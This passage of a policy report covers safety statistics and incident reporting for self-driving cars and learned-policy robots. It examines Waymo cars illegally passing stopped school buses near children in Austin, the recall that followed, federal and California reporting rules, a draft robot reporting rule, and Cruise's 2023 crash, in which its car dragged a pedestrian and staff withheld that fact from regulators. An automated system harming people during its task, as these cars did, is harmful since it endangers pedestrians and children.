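Kalra and Paddock, of the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would take less than a year and a half.

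Waymo had driven 270 million miles by the end of June, so it must have passed the 275-million-mile target in July, but that target applies only to a record with no deaths. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, raises the target to about 435 million miles. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so readers can't tell from them which target applies. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for cars that drive mostly in cities, because it includes rural highways.

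The rule of three helps with the objection about pooled versions. Waymo's percentages imply that it had recorded three serious-injury crashes by the end of March and the same number by the end of June. If so, it had none in the last 50 million miles, and the rate for that quarter's software was probably below 3 in 50 million, or 0.06 per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate of 0.23. Unless police reports are still pending for some crashes, Waymo's recent software also appears much safer than human drivers.

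### How many robot-hours are enough?

For robots, the nearest official benchmark is the rate at which people get hurt at work. US private employers record roughly 2.3 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers, who together work about 200,000 hours. To show that its robots injure people less often than that, a company would need

$$n = \frac{3 \times 200{,}000}{2.3} \approx 261{,}000$$

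robot-hours without an injury. A fleet of 96 robots working 16 hours a day logs 1,536 hours a day, so it would take 170 days.

The model would have to stay the same for all 170 days. If the company releases a new model every two weeks, each version gets about 21,500 hours. Even if nobody got hurt, the upper limit on the injury rate would be 28 per 200,000 hours, about 12 times the benchmark. If the model changes every ten minutes, each version gets 16 hours, which is too few to provide any evidence about injuries.

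Some evidence can remain valid after an update. If a frozen safety controller limits the robot's force, the company can add up the controller's operating hours across every policy it has supervised. But a new policy may make demands on the controller that earlier ones didn't, so engineers should check for this before relying on the old hours.

Another problem with the workplace benchmark is that it counts workers who strain their backs or slip on wet floors, whereas the robot's rate should count the people the robot hurts. The benchmark leaves out customers and children. Shelf-stockers often hurt themselves but seldom injure a customer, so a robot could have a lower injury rate than the benchmark and still be much more dangerous to customers than the person it replaced. The benchmark also counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a crushed hand.

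Robot-hours are a poor measure of exposure if the robot often works alone. Suppose people are within its reach for only 10% of its working time. Then it could have hit someone in only 26,100 of the 261,000 hours. The same fleet would need 1,700 days to log 261,000 hours near people.

A company can build a better benchmark before its robots arrive. For several months, it could record how often the people who stock the shelves bump into customers, drop jars or leave spills. It should also keep recording in a few similar shops that don't get robots, because otherwise a quiet season might be mistaken for a safety improvement.

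### School buses in Austin

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars were already designed to avoid holding up buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The older feature became dangerous only when another part of the system changed.

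Waymo's monitoring detected one such event on 22 September. That month, a Waymo in Atlanta also drove around a stopped school bus near students who were getting off. Media reports about the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to review its own footage. All 519 of its buses already had cameras to catch drivers who pass them illegally. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, but the videos showed Waymo cars passing buses illegally since the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

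Waymo began sending out a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. On 5 November, it wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that it had now counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, and that five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

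The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin during school bus hours. Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept driving during those hours.

Reports differ on how many violations followed the update. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* lists seven after Waymo's letter, while the district's letter lists five. NewsNation dates the latest to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout. Some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software, so these violations don't show that the fix failed.

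A violation on 1 December is better evidence, because by then every affected car had the fix. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations in Austin alone, so some of them may have had other causes that the fix didn't address. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which also suggests the August release wasn't the only cause.

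In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and two Waymo cars spent four hours there. After that, "they had another two or three violations," the district's transportation director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

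In one of the January violations, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fix that only taught cars to stay stopped couldn't have prevented this violation, because the car moved in response to a person's wrong answer.

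On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. In Austin's published counts, 19 of the 24 violations happened before the fix was complete, so NHTSA must know of many others that happened later or in other cities.

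### Did Waymo do better than human drivers?

Waymo says its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks, Claims Journal reports. The crash data support that for injuries, but illegal passes of school buses need a separate comparison. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 of these passes a year by all drivers. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would make about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. They did better than the average driver only if they accounted for more than 0.8% of the traffic that met a stopped bus.

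In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to supply the missing figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. This is the right measure of exposure here because a car that drives only at night can cover many miles without meeting a school bus.

Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, but that is weak evidence of safety. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, according to The Verge (2026). That is two or three deaths a year nationwide, while drivers in Austin alone pass buses illegally thousands of times a year. A driver could keep doing this for a very long time before hitting a child, so investigators have to count the illegal passes themselves.

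### How long to watch a fix

If the fix had done nothing, the expected number of violations in Austin over two school weeks would have been three, and the chance of seeing none would have been $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Two school weeks without a violation would therefore have been reasonable evidence that something had changed. The violation on 1 December came exactly two weeks after Waymo finished the rollout. But those weeks included Thanksgiving, when school buses don't run, so even if they had passed without a violation, the evidence would have been weaker than the 5% figure suggests.

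Showing that something changed is a low standard when children are crossing the road. Suppose the district wanted evidence of a 90% cut, to 0.15 violations a week. By the rule of three, it would need $3/0.15 = 20$ clear weeks. In general, with an old rate of $r$ and a required cut of $c$, the clear time needed is

$$t = \frac{3}{r(1-c)}.$$

A good fix can easily fail this test. If a fix cuts violations by exactly 90%, the district should still expect about three in 20 weeks, with only a 5% chance of seeing none. If it cuts them by 99%, the chance of seeing none is 74%. One violation therefore doesn't prove that a fix has failed, but the district would then have to watch for about 32 weeks in total instead of 20.

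The district's count of violations rose by five between Waymo's completion of the fix and mid-January. That period had roughly five and a half school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced about eight violations. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer. The count is compatible with anything from an 80% cut in the rate to a rise of nearly 50%, so Waymo had little reason to believe the problem was solved.

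Waymo's record may have improved since then. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The period from April to early November included about 20 school weeks, which would be enough to show a 90% cut from Austin's original rate. Such a cut would be due to changes Waymo made after the November fix. But an event can happen without a citation, like the one Waymo's monitoring found on 22 September. The district could check Waymo's claim against its bus camera footage.

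NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix also needs care, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose a fleet had 20 incidents in the two months before a fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Most incidents came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from ten to three. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version at each incident and the number of bus encounters. With both, it can compare the rate of incidents per encounter across software versions.

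Staged tests can't replace this kind of monitoring. If a car makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 bus encounters, there is a 90% chance that it will make none in 100 staged approaches. The seven buses in the parking lot could help Waymo learn how different buses' lights look, but not how often its cars would make mistakes in traffic.

A company can shorten the wait by counting events across all its cities. If the whole fleet had six violations a week instead of Austin's 1.5, five weeks without a violation would be enough to show a 90% cut. The company can also restrict the machines while it waits. The district's request would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours each school day. After the violation on 1 December, Waymo knew of a danger to children and had no good evidence that its fix worked. A temporary halt at those hours would therefore have been the better choice,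 even though Waymo could reasonably have objected that some of its passengers would then have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes.

### Warning signs that come before injuries

A robot company can't wait 170 days to learn that an update was dangerous, but it can watch leading indicators, which are events that happen more often than injuries and may predict them. Suppose each of 96 robots averages one unplanned contact with a person per 50 hours of work, or about 31 contacts a day across the fleet. If an update raised the rate by half, to about 46 a day, engineers would probably notice within a day or two.

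An indicator is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm. Waymo describes the sudden change in a vehicle's speed as one of the most important predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. There is much less evidence for robots. Tests on volunteers have measured the force and pressure at which people begin to feel pain in different parts of the body, and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 used such results to set limits for robots that work beside people. The other common indicators are plausibly connected with injury, but operators of robot fleets haven't yet published the injury records that would show how strong the connection is.

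| Indicator | What is known about its link to injury | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Force above the limit | The best supported, because tests link force and pressure to pain | A sensor in the wrist may miss a blow from the elbow |
| Unplanned contact with a person | A robot has to touch someone to strike them, but nobody knows what share of contacts injure | Most contacts may be harmless brushes |
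| Dropped loads | Weight and height determine how bad the injury could be, but not how often someone is underneath | A thousand dropped sponges matter less than one dropped jar |
| Falls | A falling biped can clearly injure someone, but the number of injuries per fall is unknown | Falls in an empty aisle count the same as falls beside a child |
| Emergency stops | The weakest, because a stop may mean danger or caution | The count also falls if the robot stops noticing people |

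Companies should also count how often the safety controller overrides the policy. Waymo's cars have a comparable safeguard, a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Overrides show that the policy is commanding dangerous movements even when nobody gets hurt, so they are a good early sign of a bad update. The count won't include dangers that the controller can't detect.

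A company can test its indicators by comparing sites. If shops with twice as many unplanned contacts also have about twice as many bruised customers, contacts are probably a good indicator of harm. One company may record too few bruises to tell, so several companies would need to pool their records.

Managers have to be careful about rewarding engineers for fewer emergency stops, because engineers can reduce the count by making the person detector less sensitive. The company should always compare the number of stops with the number of people who came near the robot, and measure how close the robot got to them before it stopped.

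### Which measurements robots can borrow

The rule of three and the checks on a fix apply unchanged to robots. A company fixing a robot that drops jars near customers should decide before the release how many attempts without a drop it needs, count only attempts in which the robot handled a jar near someone, and record the version each time.

Waymo's way of measuring exposure needs to be adapted for robots. Their exposure should be measured in hours with a person within reach and, for some faults, by a narrower count, such as the number of times a child came near while the robot was carrying something. Robot companies can collect these figures from their logs, but the logs will miss people the robot didn't detect. Austin's cameras were valuable because they worked whether or not a Waymo recognised the bus. A shop can use its ceiling cameras in the same way, with its customers' privacy in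 mind.

Robots can't yet be compared with people the way self-driving cars are compared with human drivers, because there is no benchmark for how safely people do the same work. Until someone builds one, a company can show that a new version of its robot is safer than the last, but it can't credibly advertise the robot as safer than a person.

Fenced robot arms need the least of this evidence because people are rarely within their reach. Home robots need the most, and evidence about them will be the hardest to collect. They quickly accumulate hours near people, but many of the bruises they cause may go unreported.

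## Deciding which incidents to record and report

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash record partly because a federal order requires the company to report its crashes. No such order covers robots, so a company can log every bump and dropped jar without showing the log to anyone outside. Lawmakers who want to change that have to decide which events companies must report, how quickly, and with what other data.

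### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names, currently 106. These include developers and operators of cars with an automated driving system (ADS), and makers of Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Car owners and dealers don't have to report anything.

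Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash on a public road can be reportable if the car's driving automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore can't leave out a crash just because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. The car doesn't have to hit anything itself, so a crash also counts if the car brakes sharply and the one behind swerves into a cyclist.

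| Result of the crash | Deadline for an ADS | Deadline for Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | No report |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

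The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Until the third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available every weekend and holiday, while the agency often followed up several days later. According to Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021), NHTSA also relaxed a 2015 order on exploding airbag inflators three weeks after issuing it, extending the deadline from one day to five.

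The amendment also ended most duplicate reports, monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. An ADS company no longer has to report a light bump from another vehicle that causes $1,000 of damage or less. Because of these changes, crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs periodic approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and asked for three more years of approval. The request was still pending then. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which the law firm Sidley notes may widen what companies have to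 report.

### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA uses the reports to find possible defects, and it says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. The reports are less useful for comparing companies because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so readers can't turn the counts into rates. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, but companies already know their mileage, so reporting it would take little extra work.

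NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. One crash can also produce several reports, although an incident number helps readers match them.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the crash description, whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the version of the automation. Hiding the version is a particular problem for a fleet that retrains, because outsiders then can't link a series of crashes to one release.

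The order also leaves out dangerous events without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from its closed-lane or school bus faults, so regulators got no warning of either through the order. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies. It learns of them partly from complaints and news stories. Another gap is driverless cars obstructing firefighters, a problem that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies in July to fix. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he says emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

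### Calls for more reporting, and for less

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, supports the order but objects to the redacted crash descriptions. It also criticises the rule that a company must report a crash only once it has notice of it, because a company can avoid notice by not collecting crash data. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver assistance from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't designed them to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company that has the technical ability to detect crashes to be required to do so.

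The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants NHTSA to end Level 2 reports, exempt ADS crashes with minor damage, and cut the 30-second window to five seconds. It argues that NHTSA counts the time companies spend on the reports they file but not the time they spend checking whether other crashes qualify. Carmakers received about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022.

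The Alliance has a fair point about the checking. It also complains that the data lack mileage, though it doesn't recommend adding it. A five-second window would leave out a crash in which the software steered a car into danger and the driver took control eight seconds before impact. NHTSA kept the window at 30 seconds to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control.

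### California stops counting disengagements

For years, California made companies with testing permits report disengagements, moments when the automation failed or someone switched it off for safety. The count had the same weakness as a robot's intervention rate, since it depended on how readily operators took over and how easy the roads were. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements during commercial service under a deployment permit, so the count missed much of the driving that affected the public.

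California dropped these reports in its April 2026 rules. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes what companies must report instead:

- *System failures* that made a test driver take over.
- *Immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked emergency crews, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time.
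- *Hard braking* on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed and brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Only vehicles on testing permits have to report this.
- *Collisions*, in the federal format, whatever the permit and even if the federal order ends.
- *Total miles driven.*

The braking rule is a good model for robots because software can apply it to sensor data without human judgment. Sudden braking is also worth monitoring because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022.

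The definition of immobilisation is weaker because it excludes a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on, even if the car blocks a fire engine while it waits. The Assembly paper notes that the Waymo cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not be reportable. A rule for robots should define immobilisation by how long the stop lasts instead of who ends it.

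### Occurrences under the UN rules

UN Regulation 185, still a draft, would require manufacturers to monitor how approved vehicles perform in use and report specified events, which is known as in-service monitoring and reporting. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the parallel global text, under which manufacturers would report "critical and significant occurrences". The summary doesn't define the two categories or give time limits for reporting them. "Occurrence" is broader than "crash", so the duty could cover a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone.

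UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, requires companies to report safety-critical occurrences "as soon as practical". That allows more time for complicated cases, but a company and a regulator can easily disagree about what is practical, so a fixed number of days is easier to enforce.

### What a robot company must report now

Robot companies and their customers already have some reporting duties under laws written for workplaces and consumer products. In the United States, OSHA oversees workplace safety and the CPSC oversees consumer product safety.

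| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | The injured worker's employer | A work-related death | 8 hours |
| OSHA | The injured worker's employer | A hospital admission for treatment, an amputation or the loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| CPSC | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer of a consumer product | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate if the company is unsure |
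| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Maker of a consumer product | An accident causing death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident, including serious harm to health or property | Generally 15 days after learning of it, or 10 for a death |

The AI Act's deadlines won't apply to AI inside products until August 2028, if they bind robot makers at all.

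In the United States, there may be no federal duty to report an injury that a robot causes to a customer in a shop. If a shelf-stocking robot breaks a customer's wrist, OSHA's rule doesn't apply because the customer isn't an employee, and the CPSC's doesn't apply because the robot isn't a consumer product.

None of these rules reliably identifies a faulty model. Suppose an update makes a robot reach faster, and the robot injures a worker, who is admitted to a hospital. The employer must give OSHA the place, the time, the number of people hurt and a brief description. OSHA's injury form has a field for the object that harmed the worker, but the employer could truthfully enter "robot arm" without mentioning the update. The employer may not know that the maker changed the robot's policy that morning. The CPSC and the EU's product rules require a description of the product and the hazard, but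 they have no required field for the version of a learned policy.

The AI Act has one useful provision for machines that keep learning. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A company that replaces its model every few minutes would need to save a copy of the old one immediately after the incident.

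### What is known about robot incidents

Deaths involving industrial robots go back to at least 1979, when a one-ton transfer machine crushed Robert Williams in a Ford factory in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) also describes deaths in 1981 and 1984, both of which happened after a worker went past a safety barrier while the robot still had power. These machines repeated programmed movements, so the cases are more useful for understanding barriers and maintenance than learned policies.

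OSHA's records include a similar death in 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, had the robots restarted, and watched two cycles. During the next cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area and the robot struck them on the head. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces this account. It doesn't identify the robot's maker or software, so readers can't tell whether a learned policy caused the movement.

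The Machine Record is a privately run public register of incidents involving commercial robots. It accepts a case based on one document from a regulator or court, but requires two independent sources for a news story. Each entry links to its evidence, and companies can publish a reply. These rules are sensible, but the register depends on events that have already reached officials or journalists, so it will miss most minor injuries, such as bruises in kitchens. It also can't give injury rates, because nobody publishes the total hours these robots work near people.

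Much less is publicly known about incidents involving humanoids. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputes the lawsuit's claims. OSHA wouldn't require a company to report an event like that, with nobody hurt and on company premises, even though it might reveal a lot about the robot's strength.

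### A draft rule for robots

This draft covers any robot that has a learned policy and works where people can come within reach. The company that controls the policy's updates must file the reports, and customers and remote helpers have one day to tell that company about an event.

1. *Immediately, save the evidence.* After any event in point 2, the company keeps the log and exact copies of the policy, person detector and safety controller.
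2. *Within five days, report serious events individually.* These are deaths, injuries that need more than first aid, and obstruction of an emergency response. They also include any fall by the robot, or any drop of a hot, sharp or heavy load, within two metres of a person.
3. *By the 15th of the next month, list lesser events.* These are contacts above the force limit that cause no serious injury, exits or passages blocked for more than two minutes, entry into places that are off limits, and helpers' stops that prevented an event in point 2. If three robots running the same version have the same kind of event in one day, the company reports it within five days.
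4. *Every month, report exposure.* The company gives hours worked, hours with a person within reach, and attempts at each task, separately for each model version and type of site. It also gives the number of interventions and safety-controller overrides.

An event counts as an incident if the policy controlled the robot at any time in the five minutes before it, or if the policy placed the object that caused it. The 30-second window used for cars would miss some bad grasps. The rule includes placed objects because a badly stacked carton may fall hours after the robot has left. The model version is always public.

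The five-day deadline is based on NHTSA's experience with one-day reports. For a robot that retrains, saving the model before an update replaces it is urgent, but the report can wait until someone understands what happened. OSHA's shorter deadlines would still apply to incidents involving workers.

The following six invented events show how the draft would work.

| Event | Draft rule | US federal safety report required now? |
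|---|---|---|
| A biped falls one metre from a warehouse worker and touches nobody | Five days | No |
| A gripper pinches a shop customer's finger above the force limit and leaves a bruise | Monthly | No |
| A home robot drops a kettle of boiling water beside a child, who escapes unhurt | Five days | Possibly, to the CPSC, if it suggests a dangerous defect |
| A robot kneels in front of a shop's fire exit for 12 minutes on a quiet afternoon | Monthly | No |
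| A home robot enters a bedroom that its owner had put off limits | Monthly | No, though privacy law may apply |
| A remote helper stops an arm that is swinging towards a worker's face | Monthly | No |

The draft treats the kettle incident as more serious than the pinched finger, even though only the finger incident caused an injury, because boiling water could have scarred the child for life. If the finger later needs stitches, the company has to file a five-day report, but it may never find out about the stitches unless the customer has an easy way to report them.

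A robot may not detect the worker it falls beside, so staff reports and ceiling cameras have to count as notice too. The blocked exit could also be more serious than it looks. If an update makes robots in 40 shops kneel in front of the shops' exits on the same afternoon, the three-robot rule makes the report due sooner.

### Burden and honest records

NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours to complete. It puts the total at about 19,200 hours a year across roughly 110 companies, or about 175 hours per company.

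If every touch needed a written report, robots would have far more events to report than self-driving cars do. If a fleet of 1,000 robots each worked ten hours a day and made one unplanned contact every 50 hours, the fleet would have 6,000 contacts in a 30-day month. At two hours per report, writing them up would keep about 75 people busy full time. If only contacts above the force limit must be listed, and one in a hundred exceeds it, the list would have 60 entries. Those would take less than one person's full-time work even at two hours each, and software can fill in most of the list from the log.

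A more serious risk is that reporting rules discourage companies from keeping honest records. If a company has to report only what it knows, it can save money by fitting fewer sensors. A company that detects 90 of its 100 hard contacts will also look three times as dangerous as one that detects 30 of 100. The rules should therefore require a minimum log, and regulators should publish how each company detects contacts alongside the number it reports.

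Helpers need protection as well. If managers count every emergency stop against them, helpers will wait longer before pressing the button. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s through a reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it was a crime or an accident. A robot rule could likewise bar fines for near misses that companies report on time. The protection shouldn't cover injuries, missing logs, or known dangers that the company left unfixed, because companies could then gain immunity for these just by reporting them.

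### Which reporting rules robots can use

Several parts of the car rules would work for robots unchanged: fixed deadlines, a duty to report incidents that starts when a company receives even an unconfirmed report of one, and one public form for every company. Legislators should also follow California in collecting exposure data, such as miles driven, which NHTSA still doesn't collect.

Car regulators can identify a serious crash by whether an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed. Robot incidents involve neither, so they need different reporting thresholds. Regulators can use force, treatment beyond first aid and distance from a person instead, but they will have to adjust the limits once they have some data. A $1,000 damage threshold would be especially misleading, since a harmless fall could break an expensive robot hand, while a robot could badly bruise a child without damaging any property.

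A reporting rule limited to collisions doesn't carry over from cars to robots, because robots touch things as part of their job and some of their worst near misses involve no contact. Operators of fenced robot arms could report little beyond injuries and people entering the cell. Home robots need the full rule, but with forces and distances reported instead of images, so that families don't have to send a regulator footage of their homes to report a minor injury.

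## Giving regulators and the public a full account

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported its worst crash to NHTSA within a day, as the Standing General Order then required. The report described how one of its cars hit a woman but omitted that the car then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California, and it never again carried passengers without a driver. Robot companies will face similar decisions about what to disclose when a robot injures someone, and retraining may also overwrite the policy that caused the injury before anyone can examine it.

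### Nine seconds in San Francisco

After the crash on 2 October 2023, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report together with a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

At about 9.29 p.m., a Nissan and a driverless Cruise car set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing against the signal had paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and later fled. The Cruise car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour when it hit her, about three seconds after the Nissan did.

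Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the Cruise car then ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and moved off with her underneath. It reached 7.7 miles an hour before its final stop, about nine seconds after hitting her.

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Just beforehand, the lidar sensors it relied on had detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after this kind of side impact. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error it didn't register the spot as a place to stop. It finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would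 have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

A robot could make the same kind of mistake. If it pinned a customer's hand against a shelf but detected only a bump on its elbow, its usual retreat could drag the hand along the shelf's edge.

### What Cruise knew by morning

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and Cruise's incident database held the pictures by 2.23 a.m. The car's complete 45-second video was ready at 2.14 a.m., but staff received no alert until 6.28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By 3.45 a.m. an engineering director, Matt Wood, had worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath it. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 members. Staff discussed the dragging at meetings at 6.00 and 6.45, and at least 109 people attended one or both.

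Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise and didn't mention the Nissan. Overnight, before it knew about the dragging, the communications team had drafted a line for reporters saying that the car came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. The leaders who met at 6.45 decided not to amend the company's public statement, partly because they thought an edit would hurt Cruise's credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the false line into the afternoon, along with a video that ended before the dragging. They removed the line from their notes on 13 October.

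### Five briefings in one day

Cruise planned to show officials the complete video without explaining it, then wait for questions. Nobody from Cruise raised the car's second movement in the NHTSA meeting, although a company lawyer had called it the "biggest issue candidly" beforehand, according to a colleague's notes.

| Audience on 3 October | What they saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
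| Mayor's office, morning | The complete video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10.30 a.m. | A video that kept cutting out | No |
| California DMV, 11.30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| State utilities commission, by phone, about 12.30 p.m. | Nothing; Cruise's employee remembers offering the video, but the commission's analyst doesn't | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3.30 p.m. | The complete video, several times | Yes, because the officials asked |

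The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remember playing all of it, but one disagrees, and a search of Wood's computer didn't settle the question. Either way, nobody at Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman, and the department found out from another agency.

Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video at 1.40 that afternoon and filed its written report an hour later. The order required the report to include details from before, during and after the crash, but the paralegal who drafted it didn't know about the dragging, and none of the senior staff who received the draft added that detail. A week later the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise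 finally described the second movement in its report of 3 November, after General Motors had pressed it to do so.

### The suspension, the penalties and the closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because of the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. In early November it recalled 950 driving systems to install new software that would have kept the car still after the collision.

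The penalties came later, and they concerned disclosure:

- The California Public Utilities Commission reached a settlement under which Cruise paid $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan for complying with the reporting order, as Fortune (2024) reported. NHTSA also required quarterly meetings for at least two years, according to Motor Authority.
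- In November 2024, Cruise admitted a federal charge of providing a false record and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on conditions that include annual compliance reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand and growing competition.

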